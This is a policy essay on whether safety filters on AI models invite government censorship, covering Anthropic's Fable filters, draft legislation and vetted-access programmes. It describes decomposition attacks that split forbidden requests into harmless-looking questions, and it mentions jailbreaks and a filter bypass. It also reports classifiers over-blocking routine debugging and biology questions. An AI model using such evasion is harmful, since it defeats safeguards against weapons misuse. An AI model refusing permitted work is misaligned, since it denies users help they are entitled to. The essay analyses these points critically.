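This explains well how harmless discussion can suffer as a side effect, but it fits the fear of deliberate abuse less well. If a future official pressed a company to block criticism of a war, the official would be targeting speech, and the doctrines would apply again. The official could avoid them only by presenting the demand as a safety measure, and that pretext would work only while nobody could examine it. The argument that filters could enable deliberate censorship therefore depends heavily on the two premises about secrecy and attribution.

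SpeechMap illustrates the attribution problem with Fable's biology filter. Officials may have asked for nothing about biology, they may have been ready to ask but found the existing filter strict enough, or they may have made demands that the filter already met. The essay concludes that outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, and that public records requests would not help because a company that complies in advance leaves no written record.

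SpeechMap's claim that the origin of a filter is "unrecoverable even in principle" is too strong. It holds if officials never voiced a demand, but if they did, there may be emails, notes and witnesses. SpeechMap itself points out that lawsuits and leaks eventually exposed government pressure on social media companies. The record could stay hidden for years, though, and by then it may be too late to object.

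The essay takes its legal framework from Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale. A *prior restraint* is a government act that stops expression before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. The original examples were the licences that printers needed in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), which develops an idea from his earlier *Old School/New School Speech Regulation* (2014), Balkin argues that governments now control much speech indirectly, by pressing the companies that carry it, and that this brings back many features of licensing. When a platform blocks a post, no court has found the post unlawful. The author has to wait for the company's staff or software to give permission, and may get no reasons or hearing. Balkin calls this *digital prior restraint*. He acknowledges that it differs from the classic kind, since a private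 company does the blocking and often removes material that has already appeared.

Balkin also explains why such companies block too much. He uses the term *collateral censorship* for the state threatening one party to control the speech of another. A newspaper has an interest in defending its own reporters, but a platform has little interest in defending one stranger among millions, and losing that stranger harms it much less than repeated legal penalties would.

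SpeechMap extends this idea from distributing speech to writing it. Balkin's platforms block what somebody has already written, whereas a chatbot's refusal can prevent the text from being written at all. Nobody can count the essays that people gave up on because the software would not help. In SpeechMap's view, the comparison with printing also applies here, because the licensing authorities only needed to control the presses and left people free to talk in the town square.

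SpeechMap argues that when an AI refuses to help with an essay, the refusal works like a tax on the subject, even though the user can still write the essay alone. If AI takes over much of the work of writing on most subjects, the subjects it refuses will take comparatively more effort to write about, and people will write about them less. This effect grows as more people come to depend on AI for their writing.

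The weight of the tax depends on the user's alternatives. When Fable routes a question to an older model, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, which is small for many questions. The tax would be much heavier if every leading developer blocked the same subject, as might happen if they all followed one government-backed standard. The comparison to a tax also fits prose better than exploits. Someone refused help with an essay on cyberwarfare has to do more reading and typing, but someone refused a working exploit may be unable to produce one at all, which is the filter's purpose.

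SpeechMap's own evidence of lost speech is modest. When it ran its standard prompts on the returned Fable 5, only a small fraction of the answers had changed. The essay's author also drafted it with Claude ("Fable 5, as far as I know"), so the filtered model apparently helped write a criticism of its own filter. SpeechMap replies that the important change was in who controls the boundary, which no test of a model's answers can reveal. The distinction is fair, but it means that refusal statistics cannot support this part of the argument. Anthropic also later relaxed the filter, which counts against this part.

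Balkin's theory also has an exception that may cover chatbots. He sees no special problem of collateral censorship when the threatened company and the speaker belong to the same firm, or when one publishes the other. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own product, so it may count as the company's speech. If it does, the company is more like a newspaper than a platform and has its own reasons to defend what it produces. But Balkin's worry fully applies if the chatbot is the user's writing tool, as SpeechMap assumes. Both descriptions are partly right, because the user chooses the subject and the model supplies most of the words.

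### Tools that serve any purpose

Ball and Hackemann provide the most systematic support for the first two premises in a paper they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They start from a common definition of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and point out that it does not specify whose intentions and values. A developer can train a model to withhold historical facts or political opinions the same way it trains one to withhold instructions for a bomb. Researchers who make refusals harder to bypass are therefore also improving tools that a future censor could use.

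Governments can exploit this by passing laws, as China has done, but developers can also do it on their own. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Grok's tone soon shifted, apparently because someone had edited the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Some of the edits, including one that told Grok to be more "politically incorrect", led it to praise Hitler. The episode supports the premise that these tools work on any topic, but it doesn't show that government requirements are the main danger, because no government had asked for the changes.

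Since every form of alignment suppresses some answers, Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count alignment as misuse when it violates internationally recognized human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or when it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. A ban on mentioning a massacre is clearly misuse by this definition, and a filter that blocks only recipes for nerve gas presumably is not. The definition is much harder to apply to a filter that blocks a good deal of ordinary virology to stop a few dangerous requests, and required filters are likely to produce cases like this. Ball and Hackemann admit that judgements about borderline cases depend partly on the culture of the person making them.

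People who make this argument think misuse of the filters is becoming more likely for several reasons. More people now get information from AI. In a survey of six countries, the share who used generative AI every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. A few companies supply most of the models. And if adapting a model to each country is expensive, a developer may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, which would let that country's government restrict what people elsewhere can read. This effect is probably stronger for rules that require retraining than for rules that require classifiers, because a company can run a classifier in one country and leave it off in another.

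The paper answers objections from two opposite directions. Some libertarians would go further and stop alignment research altogether. They argue that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody expects Microsoft to inspect the documents people write in Word. They might even welcome jailbreaks as protection against censorship, much as people in repressive countries use virtual private networks to get around internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann reject this because models without safeguards would make crime and terrorism easier. They also cite reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, and expect alignment to matter more as AI systems act with less supervision.

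Other critics think the warning is exaggerated, because governments that want to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done. The paper mentions this objection without rebutting it, though it could have replied that users are more likely to notice when a chatbot is banned than when it leaves something out. Another objection is that the law already prevents abuse. The paper responds that this is true only where courts are independent and the state can verify compliance. Many countries have no comparable legislation. The paper concedes that the US Constitution would probably prevent the government from mandating censorship, but might protect a private owner who slants a model. In the United States, the main remaining risks are therefore informal pressure and the companies themselves.

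Ball and Hackemann do not oppose filters, but they want independent auditors to see how developers align their models, and public tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's help. They also want enough competition that a user who distrusts one model can switch to another.

### Who would accept a filter requirement

American civil-liberties groups share many of these worries but disagree about whether any rule on outputs could be acceptable. The most sceptical are the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organization. R Street's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China* cites February 2024 testimony to Congress in which FIRE's head, Greg Lukianoff, asked whether a small group of regulators, established companies and politicians should decide which answers are too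 dangerous for the public to hear. R Street wants the government to prosecute fraud and extortion under the laws against those crimes, rather than supervise in advance what AI systems may say.

That approach suits harms that a court can deal with afterwards, but it offers much less protection against a released virus. R Street's main example is a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, not weapons, so R Street never has to address this problem. It also argues that a model trained to evade forbidden subjects becomes less trustworthy on everything else. This may be true of a model that has learned to lie or evade questions, but it is less plausible for a separate classifier, which blocks an answer without changing the model.

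In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security or some other public good. This pattern is a good reason to examine such calls closely, but some of the earlier technologies really were dangerous.

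FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) allows for slightly more regulation. It argues that existing law covers many of the harms, that fear of liability leads developers to suppress lawful answers, and that any new law should be narrow and aimed at conduct. A ban on knowingly helping someone build a weapon might meet that standard, but a duty to block whole fields of biology would not.

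FIRE is at least as worried about officials pressuring AI companies without a law. Its *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes a letter that Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent to OpenAI in July 2025. ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey threatened to investigate the company for misleading consumers. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Bailey calling such answers a "new wave of censorship", so each side accused the other of censorship. No lawsuit followed. As a remedy, FIRE supports the SMART Act, a proposed federal law that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot makers about moderating content. FIRE also suggests similar reforms for the states, which would be needed to cover a state official like Bailey.

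Jacob Mchangama, who directs the research centre The Future of Free Speech, sees the same pressure in many countries. His *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* describes a Senate hearing at which a Google executive had to explain false and defamatory stories that its Gemma model had produced about Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn told the executive to "shut it down", and the next day Google disabled consumer access to the model. This is a less clear case of censorship than Bailey's letter, since Google had good reason to stop publishing defamatory falsehoods whatever a senator thought of them. Mchangama objects to officials who go well beyond clearly illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, so his position would leave room for some limits.

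The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objects mainly to arbitrary rules. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the group six days after the order against Fable, Noble and McSherry (2026) recall that the EFF challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish that code is speech. They see the same constitutional concerns in restrictions on access to AI models. The EFF considers export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse", especially when officials impose them without clear standards, and suspects that this order may have been another attempt to punish Anthropic.

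Even so, the group accepts that serious cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded. It thinks the Fable order failed that test, partly because other models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls. If Anthropic was right that no rival matched Mythos 5, treating its model differently was easier to justify, though the government still owed the company an explanation.

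*We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and that this puts protected expression at risk. In July, Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* had suggested that the administration's approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", because a drug company at least knows that it needs the Food and Drug Administration's approval and what evidence to submit.

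In December 2024, staff of the Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control the output of AI models through its policies on bias and misinformation. The report is partisan and is not about weapons or hacking, but it helps explain why the premise about later officials appeals to people with opposing politics. Republicans feared what Democratic officials would do with influence over AI, and critics of the Trump administration now make some of the same civil-liberties arguments.

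SpeechMap objects to unaccountable filters. It calls for companies to disclose every refusal, with a reason and the name of the model that answered, and to publish refusal statistics by topic. Above all, it calls for the public to be told what officials demanded, under what authority and by what standard. The essay says the public should know this regardless of whether one thinks the filters should exist. Such disclosure would largely remove the argument's premises about secret talks and untraceable demands. It would not satisfy R Street, because officials would still decide which answers are too dangerous.

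### From possible to likely

Three of the premises are enough to show that misuse is possible. If the filtering system works on any topic, officials decide what counts as dangerous, and their successors inherit that power, then someone could one day use the system against lawful speech. But democracies keep many powers that could be misused. A tax office can audit the president's critics, and some have, yet few people conclude that a country should have no tax office. Instead, they ask how tempting the misuse is and what would prevent it.

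On that second question, secrecy and the difficulty of tracing demands make misuse more likely, because an official who expects to go unnoticed has less to lose, but they do not establish how much more likely. Over-compliance leads most directly to a different harm. A frightened company will block too much in the area that worries officials, as Anthropic did when its new classifier caught routine debugging, but that does not make the filter spread to politics.

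To show that political misuse is likely, critics would also have to show that officials want to suppress lawful answers and that a filter requirement makes this much easier than it already is. Bailey's letter is good evidence that some officials want to, but poor evidence that a requirement would help them, because Bailey used consumer-protection law and needed no safety classifier. Companies had also built their classifiers before any government demanded them. A requirement does give officials a regular way to examine a company's safeguards and ask for changes, and the Fable order showed that a company can lose a lot by refusing. Both could plausibly help an official with political aims, but none of these critics has shown a required filter on weapons or hacking turning into a filter on opinion.

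Balkin gives the best argument that censorship is likely, not just possible. As social media companies became better at finding and removing material, governments asked more of them, because the companies could no longer claim that the task was impossible. The companies built better tools to meet these demands, and the better tools led to further demands. If AI companies follow the same path, a precise filter for one subject will lead to requests for others. But this process starts with the ability to filter, whether or not a law requires it. The argument therefore also counts against voluntary classifiers, which SpeechMap is willing to tolerate and Ball and Hackemann consider necessary.

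Balkin's account of over-blocking also assumes that a company loses little by turning a few people away. This is less true of AI developers, whose blocked users include programmers and biologists who can pay for a rival model. The risk of losing such customers may help explain why Anthropic relaxed both filters, but it would do little to protect subjects that few customers ask about, such as a small religious movement or a massacre in another country. If an official tried to extend a required filter, a company would lose the least business by blocking those subjects.

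## The argument for requiring filters on dangerous capabilities

Competition can push companies to loosen their filters, which safety advocates see as a reason for a law, though it may reassure people who fear censorship. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models and one blocks more questions about viruses. Biologists who tire of the refusals move to the other, and the careful company has to relax its filter or lose their business. This can happen even if neither company is reckless, because a strict filter reduces revenue right away and the company may never lose money because of a loose one.

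Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make AI's risks more acute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice and rival companies then take an interest in that practice. If this effect is as strong as he believes, voluntary restraint is more stable than the example of the two companies suggests. But he still wants a law, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The worst filter in the industry matters more than the average one, because someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the weakest filter.

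A national law offers limited protection, because the weakest filter may belong to a foreign company, and an open-weight model may have none. Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and action against distillation. Those measures might slow foreign developers, but they would not affect models that anyone can already download.

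The other main reason for a law is the size of the possible harm. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He expects severe biological risks to be harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse. Nobody can recall a virus once it is released, whereas a software company can patch a flaw.

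Punishment works poorly for harm of this kind. An attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison, and no negligent company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for the harm they cause through carelessness, but doesn't think liability is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a safety commentator who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees, calling liability a vital tool that "cannot do the job on its own" (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

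To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a filter wrongly blocks a million requests a year and each refusal wastes five minutes of the user's time. Users lose about 83,000 hours in total. If the filter also lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by one in a thousand, it saves 100 lives a year on average, and most people would accept the refusals. If it lowers the chance by only one in a hundred million, it saves an average of one life every thousand years. The case for the filter therefore depends on how large the danger is, which officials may not be able to estimate well. Five minutes also understates the harm of some refusals, such as one that stops a vaccine project.

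Advocates also argue that the restricted set of answers is small and is defined by what an answer lets someone do. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists four categories: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, AI systems that slip out of human control, and the use of AI to automate research in ways that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems". Only the first two have much to do with what a chatbot tells its users. Some politicians would start with a different short list. Semafor reports that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, on a bill about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats.

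### What Anthropic has asked lawmakers for

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices. Amodei explains in the June essay that rules written before the risks were clear could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series, ended that uncertainty. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for the four risks, and the government could block or reverse a release if the results were bad enough. He wants to limit this power to those risks and protect companies against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

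Under Amodei's proposal, the requirement to use a filter would come from a risk assessment, not from a law that explicitly mandates filters. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if an assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A model that could help design a dangerous virus might therefore pass because a classifier reliably kept the design from users. The developer would then have to keep the classifier in place.

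In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal court. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* adds that no other department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

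The draft's main competitor is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to CFO Dive, that bill would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk".

| Route | Who decides | Grounds for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order against Fable 5, June 2026 | The commerce secretary, by letter | A general risk of foreign military use |
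| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, possibly only through a court | One of four violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found significant catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds, from one of three causes |

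Amodei's November essay goes further than the draft. He now wants the government to be able to block the training and internal use of models as well as their release. He would target models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). He still wants to limit officials through a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". But the list of risks has become less definite. In June he said the power "must be scoped" to four risks. The November essay names biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, then adds "other key national security risks".

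Those last words matter for the censorship argument because governments have described leaks, protests and unwelcome journalism as threats to national security. Amodei was sketching principles rather than drafting a statute, and a bill could define the term narrowly. Still, Amodei, the most prominent advocate of a closed list, had reopened it within five months without pressure from a censor.

### Safety groups that want stricter rules

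Several groups that don't sell models found Anthropic's draft too weak. Shakeel Hashim objected in the AI publication Transformer that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He also objected that it made a dangerous model much harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally angry".

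Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Anthropic had given nearly the same warning in June about what its framework called "evaluator shopping", and had suggested licences, official ratings and randomly assigning evaluators to companies. The FRONTIER Act would at least have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audited, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

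The groups also object to preemption, the use of federal law to override state law. The draft would displace state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Bullock (2026) had already made a similar complaint about an earlier federal proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, he judged it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, though he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" overall.

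The limits on the blocking power that anger safety groups are roughly the ones a civil-liberties lawyer would ask for. A high threshold, a short list of causes and a judge make it harder for an official to misuse the power. They also make it slower to stop a model that really is dangerous, and the requirement of an *imminent* risk could be hard to satisfy before anyone has tried to misuse the model. Licensing evaluators might give safety groups some of what they want without this conflict, since it would improve the evidence without giving officials more discretion to block models. But the officials who issued the licences would gain some influence over the evaluators' results.

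### Replies to the censorship argument

Supporters can accept that a classifier can be trained to recognize any subject and still deny that a safety rule would spread to opinions. They distinguish technical instructions from viewpoints. A method for growing a pathogen works whatever its reader believes, while criticism of a war has an effect only if it persuades someone. An official who wanted to restrict that criticism too would have to explain how it helps anyone make a weapon. The legal scholar Peter Salib goes further and argues that an AI model's outputs are not protected speech at all.

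The distinction is sound for clear cases, and it answers the complaint that "dangerous" can mean anything, but it is harder to preserve in a working filter. Fable 5's first biology classifier diverted most biology questions, so for a few weeks a rule about function became close to a rule about a topic. This was over-blocking rather than political censorship, but that difference may not reassure scientists whose harmless questions are diverted as a precaution.

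The list of covered risks can also grow, since Anthropic's framework expects governments to adjust it as they learn more about what models can do. Amodei gives a good reason for this in the June essay. With a fixed list of safety requirements, a company can spend 95% of its effort on requirements that turn out to matter little, while the biggest danger isn't on the list. Critics fear this flexibility. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting an agency update the tests but keeping for itself the power to add new risks. This would cause delay, which Amodei considers one of the main dangers.

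Another reply is that officials already have the power to stop a model. Howard Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with a letter, without publishing a test result or going to court. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Anthropic could have answered with its evidence that Kimi K2.7 and other models found the same flaws, and on the facts now public, the department would probably have lost.

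However, a statute restrains officials only if it replaces the powers they were using before. If Congress adds a careful procedure but leaves export controls as they are, an official in a hurry will use those instead. The draft bans suspensions by other routes, but this may not fully solve the problem. Lutnick's order was formally a licence requirement, not a suspension, so the government's lawyers could argue that the ban did not cover it. None of these proposals would stop an official from privately pressuring a company by telephone.

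Supporters can also point out that companies already filter, so the choice is whether that filtering has public oversight. Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish a risk report every six months and to mark any redactions. Outside evaluators would publish reviews of those reports and say whether the redactions were appropriate. Outsiders would then have much more to examine than they do now.

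The proposed disclosures would mainly reveal filters that are too weak. A developer would have to publish a new report if it released a model under materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one. The framework does not require a report when a developer makes its filters much stricter, nor does it require figures on refused harmless requests. A company that tripled its safety margin after a call from an official might not have to disclose the change. Lawmakers could easily correct this by requiring the refusal statistics that SpeechMap calls for, broken down by subject.

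Finally, a government that wants to censor does not need an AI safety law to do it. The Trump administration used no such law when, in a dispute over military contracts, it took measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that a judge barred the administration from enforcing those measures because they unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech.

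But officials had feuded openly with Anthropic, so their motive was easier to prove than it would be after a quiet request during a routine safety review. Amodei writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. The civil-liberties proposals in his June essay cover autonomous weapons, the bulk purchase of personal data, and access to AI advice for people facing government action, but they don't address officials pressing a company about what its model may say.

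### Whether the rules serve the companies that propose them

Anthropic would be subject to the law it is helping to write, and so would its rivals. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes David Sacks accusing a "doomer industrial complex" of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The administration he worked for later moved towards reviewing models before release, so at least some of his colleagues came to take the danger seriously.

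Some people who see value in regulation share this suspicion. Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race produces bad results and that rules can change companies' incentives. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. From the right, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says Amodei is asking the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every leading company, and reports that the idea was received coldly outside Anthropic.

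One way a leading firm could gain is by supporting expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford. Anthropic's framework gives little reason to suspect this, because it covers only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt. Large developers also disagree about which rules they want. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports a split over a proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. The exemption does create a safety risk, since a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply. The framework acknowledges that the computing power needed may fall and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

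A firm could also support mild rules to prevent severe ones. The October draft fits this pattern better. It was weaker than a bill already before Congress, would have overridden some state laws, and let developers pay evaluators who certified themselves. Anthropic may have thought a modest bill was more likely to pass, or wanted to avoid another order like the one against Fable. Its June framework had opposed preemption by any federal law weaker than its strongest proposals, which makes the October wording hard to explain as a matter of principle.

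Neither kind of self-interest would show that the rules are bad. Bullock and Calvin have no model to sell, and they want more regulation than Anthropic proposed. Suspicion of regulatory capture is a better reason to examine who pays the evaluators and which state laws would disappear than to reject limits on help with biological weapons.

### Whether Anthropic invited the order against Fable

SE Gyges argued in *Did Anthropic Ask for This?* that calling for a power to block models had invited arbitrary use of that power. The government blocked a release by Amodei's company in the same month that he published his proposal to let it block releases.

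This is a weak explanation of the order. Lutnick relied on export-control powers that Anthropic had not created and that the White House had reportedly already threatened to use. Lutnick's letter also lacked the third-party assessment, fixed list of risks and protection against favouritism that Amodei had proposed.

Gyges has a better point about persuasion. Amodei had told the public that such models were "tools of global and national strategic consequence". An official who believed that would need little evidence to act quickly. After that statement, Anthropic was poorly placed to argue that a bypass of Fable's filters was a minor software bug.

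The objection also applies to future laws, because the person who proposes a power does not control the final text. Congress could accept the case for blocking dangerous models and leave out the protections Amodei attached to it. The FRONTIER Act already gives the initial decision to the Commerce Department, while Anthropic's draft gives it to a court, and the safety groups that prefer the Act consider this an improvement.

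## The argument for vetting users and binding officials by procedure

Most filters give everyone the same refusal, whether the person asking is a virologist at a vaccine company or a stranger with a new account. A third group of writers accepts that some capabilities need control, but wants access to depend on who is asking and wants the officials who influence the controls to follow public rules. No single author defends the whole position. AI researchers and companies have developed the argument for vetting users, while lawyers and critics of the Fable settlement have supplied most of the argument for binding officials.

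### One question, two answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) considers a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both a vaccine designer and someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system need the answer. A filter that blocks the answer obstructs the designer, but one that allows it makes possible a *decomposition attack*, in which an attacker splits a forbidden request into ordinary-looking questions. The rest of the conversation hardly helps to distinguish the two users, because an attacker can invent a job and a reason for asking.

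Wybitul, a researcher at ETH Zurich, would have the company check facts about the user that are harder to fake. The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. For a dangerous pathogen, they might separately rate the methods for obtaining it, growing it and purifying it.
2. The company chooses a check for each category. In Wybitul's example, basic biology needs none, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
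3. While the model is answering, a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to a restricted category.
4. If it does, the system looks up the user's credentials. A certified virologist gets the answer, and an unknown user gets a refusal that names the missing credential. If the classifier is unsure, the system can answer but log the exchange for review.

Wybitul argues that this can only be an improvement for questions a company already refuses, because the virologist gains a way to get an answer and nobody else loses one. But that assumes the company doesn't tighten its public filter. Once experts have another way to get answers, they have less reason to complain about refusals, so the company has less to lose by blocking more questions. Anthropic's record so far doesn't support this worry, since it loosened Fable's filters in the same months that it was widening vetted access.

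Vetting would hinder decomposition attacks if a company extended it to questions it now answers freely, but this would burden some legitimate users. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, which companies might well accept. But that figure is little guide to who would be asking, and a student or a reporter is unlikely to have a biosafety certificate.

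The system also depends on a classifier, and an attacker who fools the classifier never reaches the credential check. Wybitul proposes building the check into the model. A developer would remove the knowledge in each restricted category from the main model and put it in a small module that switches on only when the model needs it. Switching the module on would trigger the check. An attacker could avoid the check by keeping the module off, but would then lose the knowledge too. Wybitul calls this method entirely theoretical. If it works, a censor will also be able to easily block any subject that a developer can isolate in a module, which is the kind of misuse Ball and Hackemann worry about.

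### The same model, filtered and less filtered

Companies have since built simpler versions of vetted access, mostly for computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on February 5. By April OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less security work. For biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

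The filtered Fable and the less filtered Mythos are still one model in their November versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In October Anthropic reorganized its programme for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
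|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized break-ins, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| US government role in review | None mentioned | None mentioned | Takes part in every review |

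Even the top tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference, and the classifiers still sometimes block permitted work.

The engineer with the clinic login page could probably get Defense Access within days and use Mythos to confirm that the flaw was real. Getting a working exploit to show the sceptical manager would be harder. The engineer's firm would need its own testing team, background checks, and proof of a security programme, such as a recognized certificate or a paid scheme for reporting bugs that has run for at least a year. A small software firm may have none of these and would then have to hire outside testers, who would need Anthropic's approval both for their own access and for using it for a client.

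Credentials show who people are and what training they have, but not what they intend. A vetted account can also be stolen, which is presumably why Anthropic requires frequent changes of access keys. It also normally keeps participants' data so it can watch for misuse.

### Anonymity and unequal access

Users can't ask anonymously about subjects that require an identity check. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the arrangement as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without their filters. The records this creates could be awkward for a researcher studying a government's own spyware, or for a laboratory worker who wants to know whether an employer's experiments are safe.

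Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and auditing tools that protect users' identities. These would limit what the company's staff see, but the company would still hold records that a government might demand. A better reply to the privacy concern is that vetting doesn't deprive anyone of an anonymous answer if the company would otherwise have refused to give one. That applies to most of the current programmes, but not to the wider use that Wybitul also proposes, where people would have to identify themselves to get answers they can now get anonymously.

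Vetting also favours people whom institutions already recognize. A biosafety certificate that exists in Switzerland may have no equivalent in a poorer country, and a capable researcher there would then get the same refusal as an attacker. Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and reviewing such applicants by hand in the meantime. Manual review could help a few people, but it is slow and brings back the personal discretion that fixed credentials were supposed to remove.

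Early access to Mythos depended heavily on Anthropic's judgement. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying the company for the preview version, which more than 200 companies and governments could use by early June. One expansion added about 150 organizations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from most people. A security firm without access could fall behind a rival that has it, so the two AI companies gained considerable power over the cybersecurity industry.

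The October programme partly answers this objection. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains open-source software can now apply for the lowest tier with an ordinary paid subscription. But individuals cannot get the higher tiers, however skilled they are, and their only remedy after a rejection is to reapply to the same company after seven days. In another version of the programme's rules, Anthropic says it expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and nobody outside the company reviews those mistakes.

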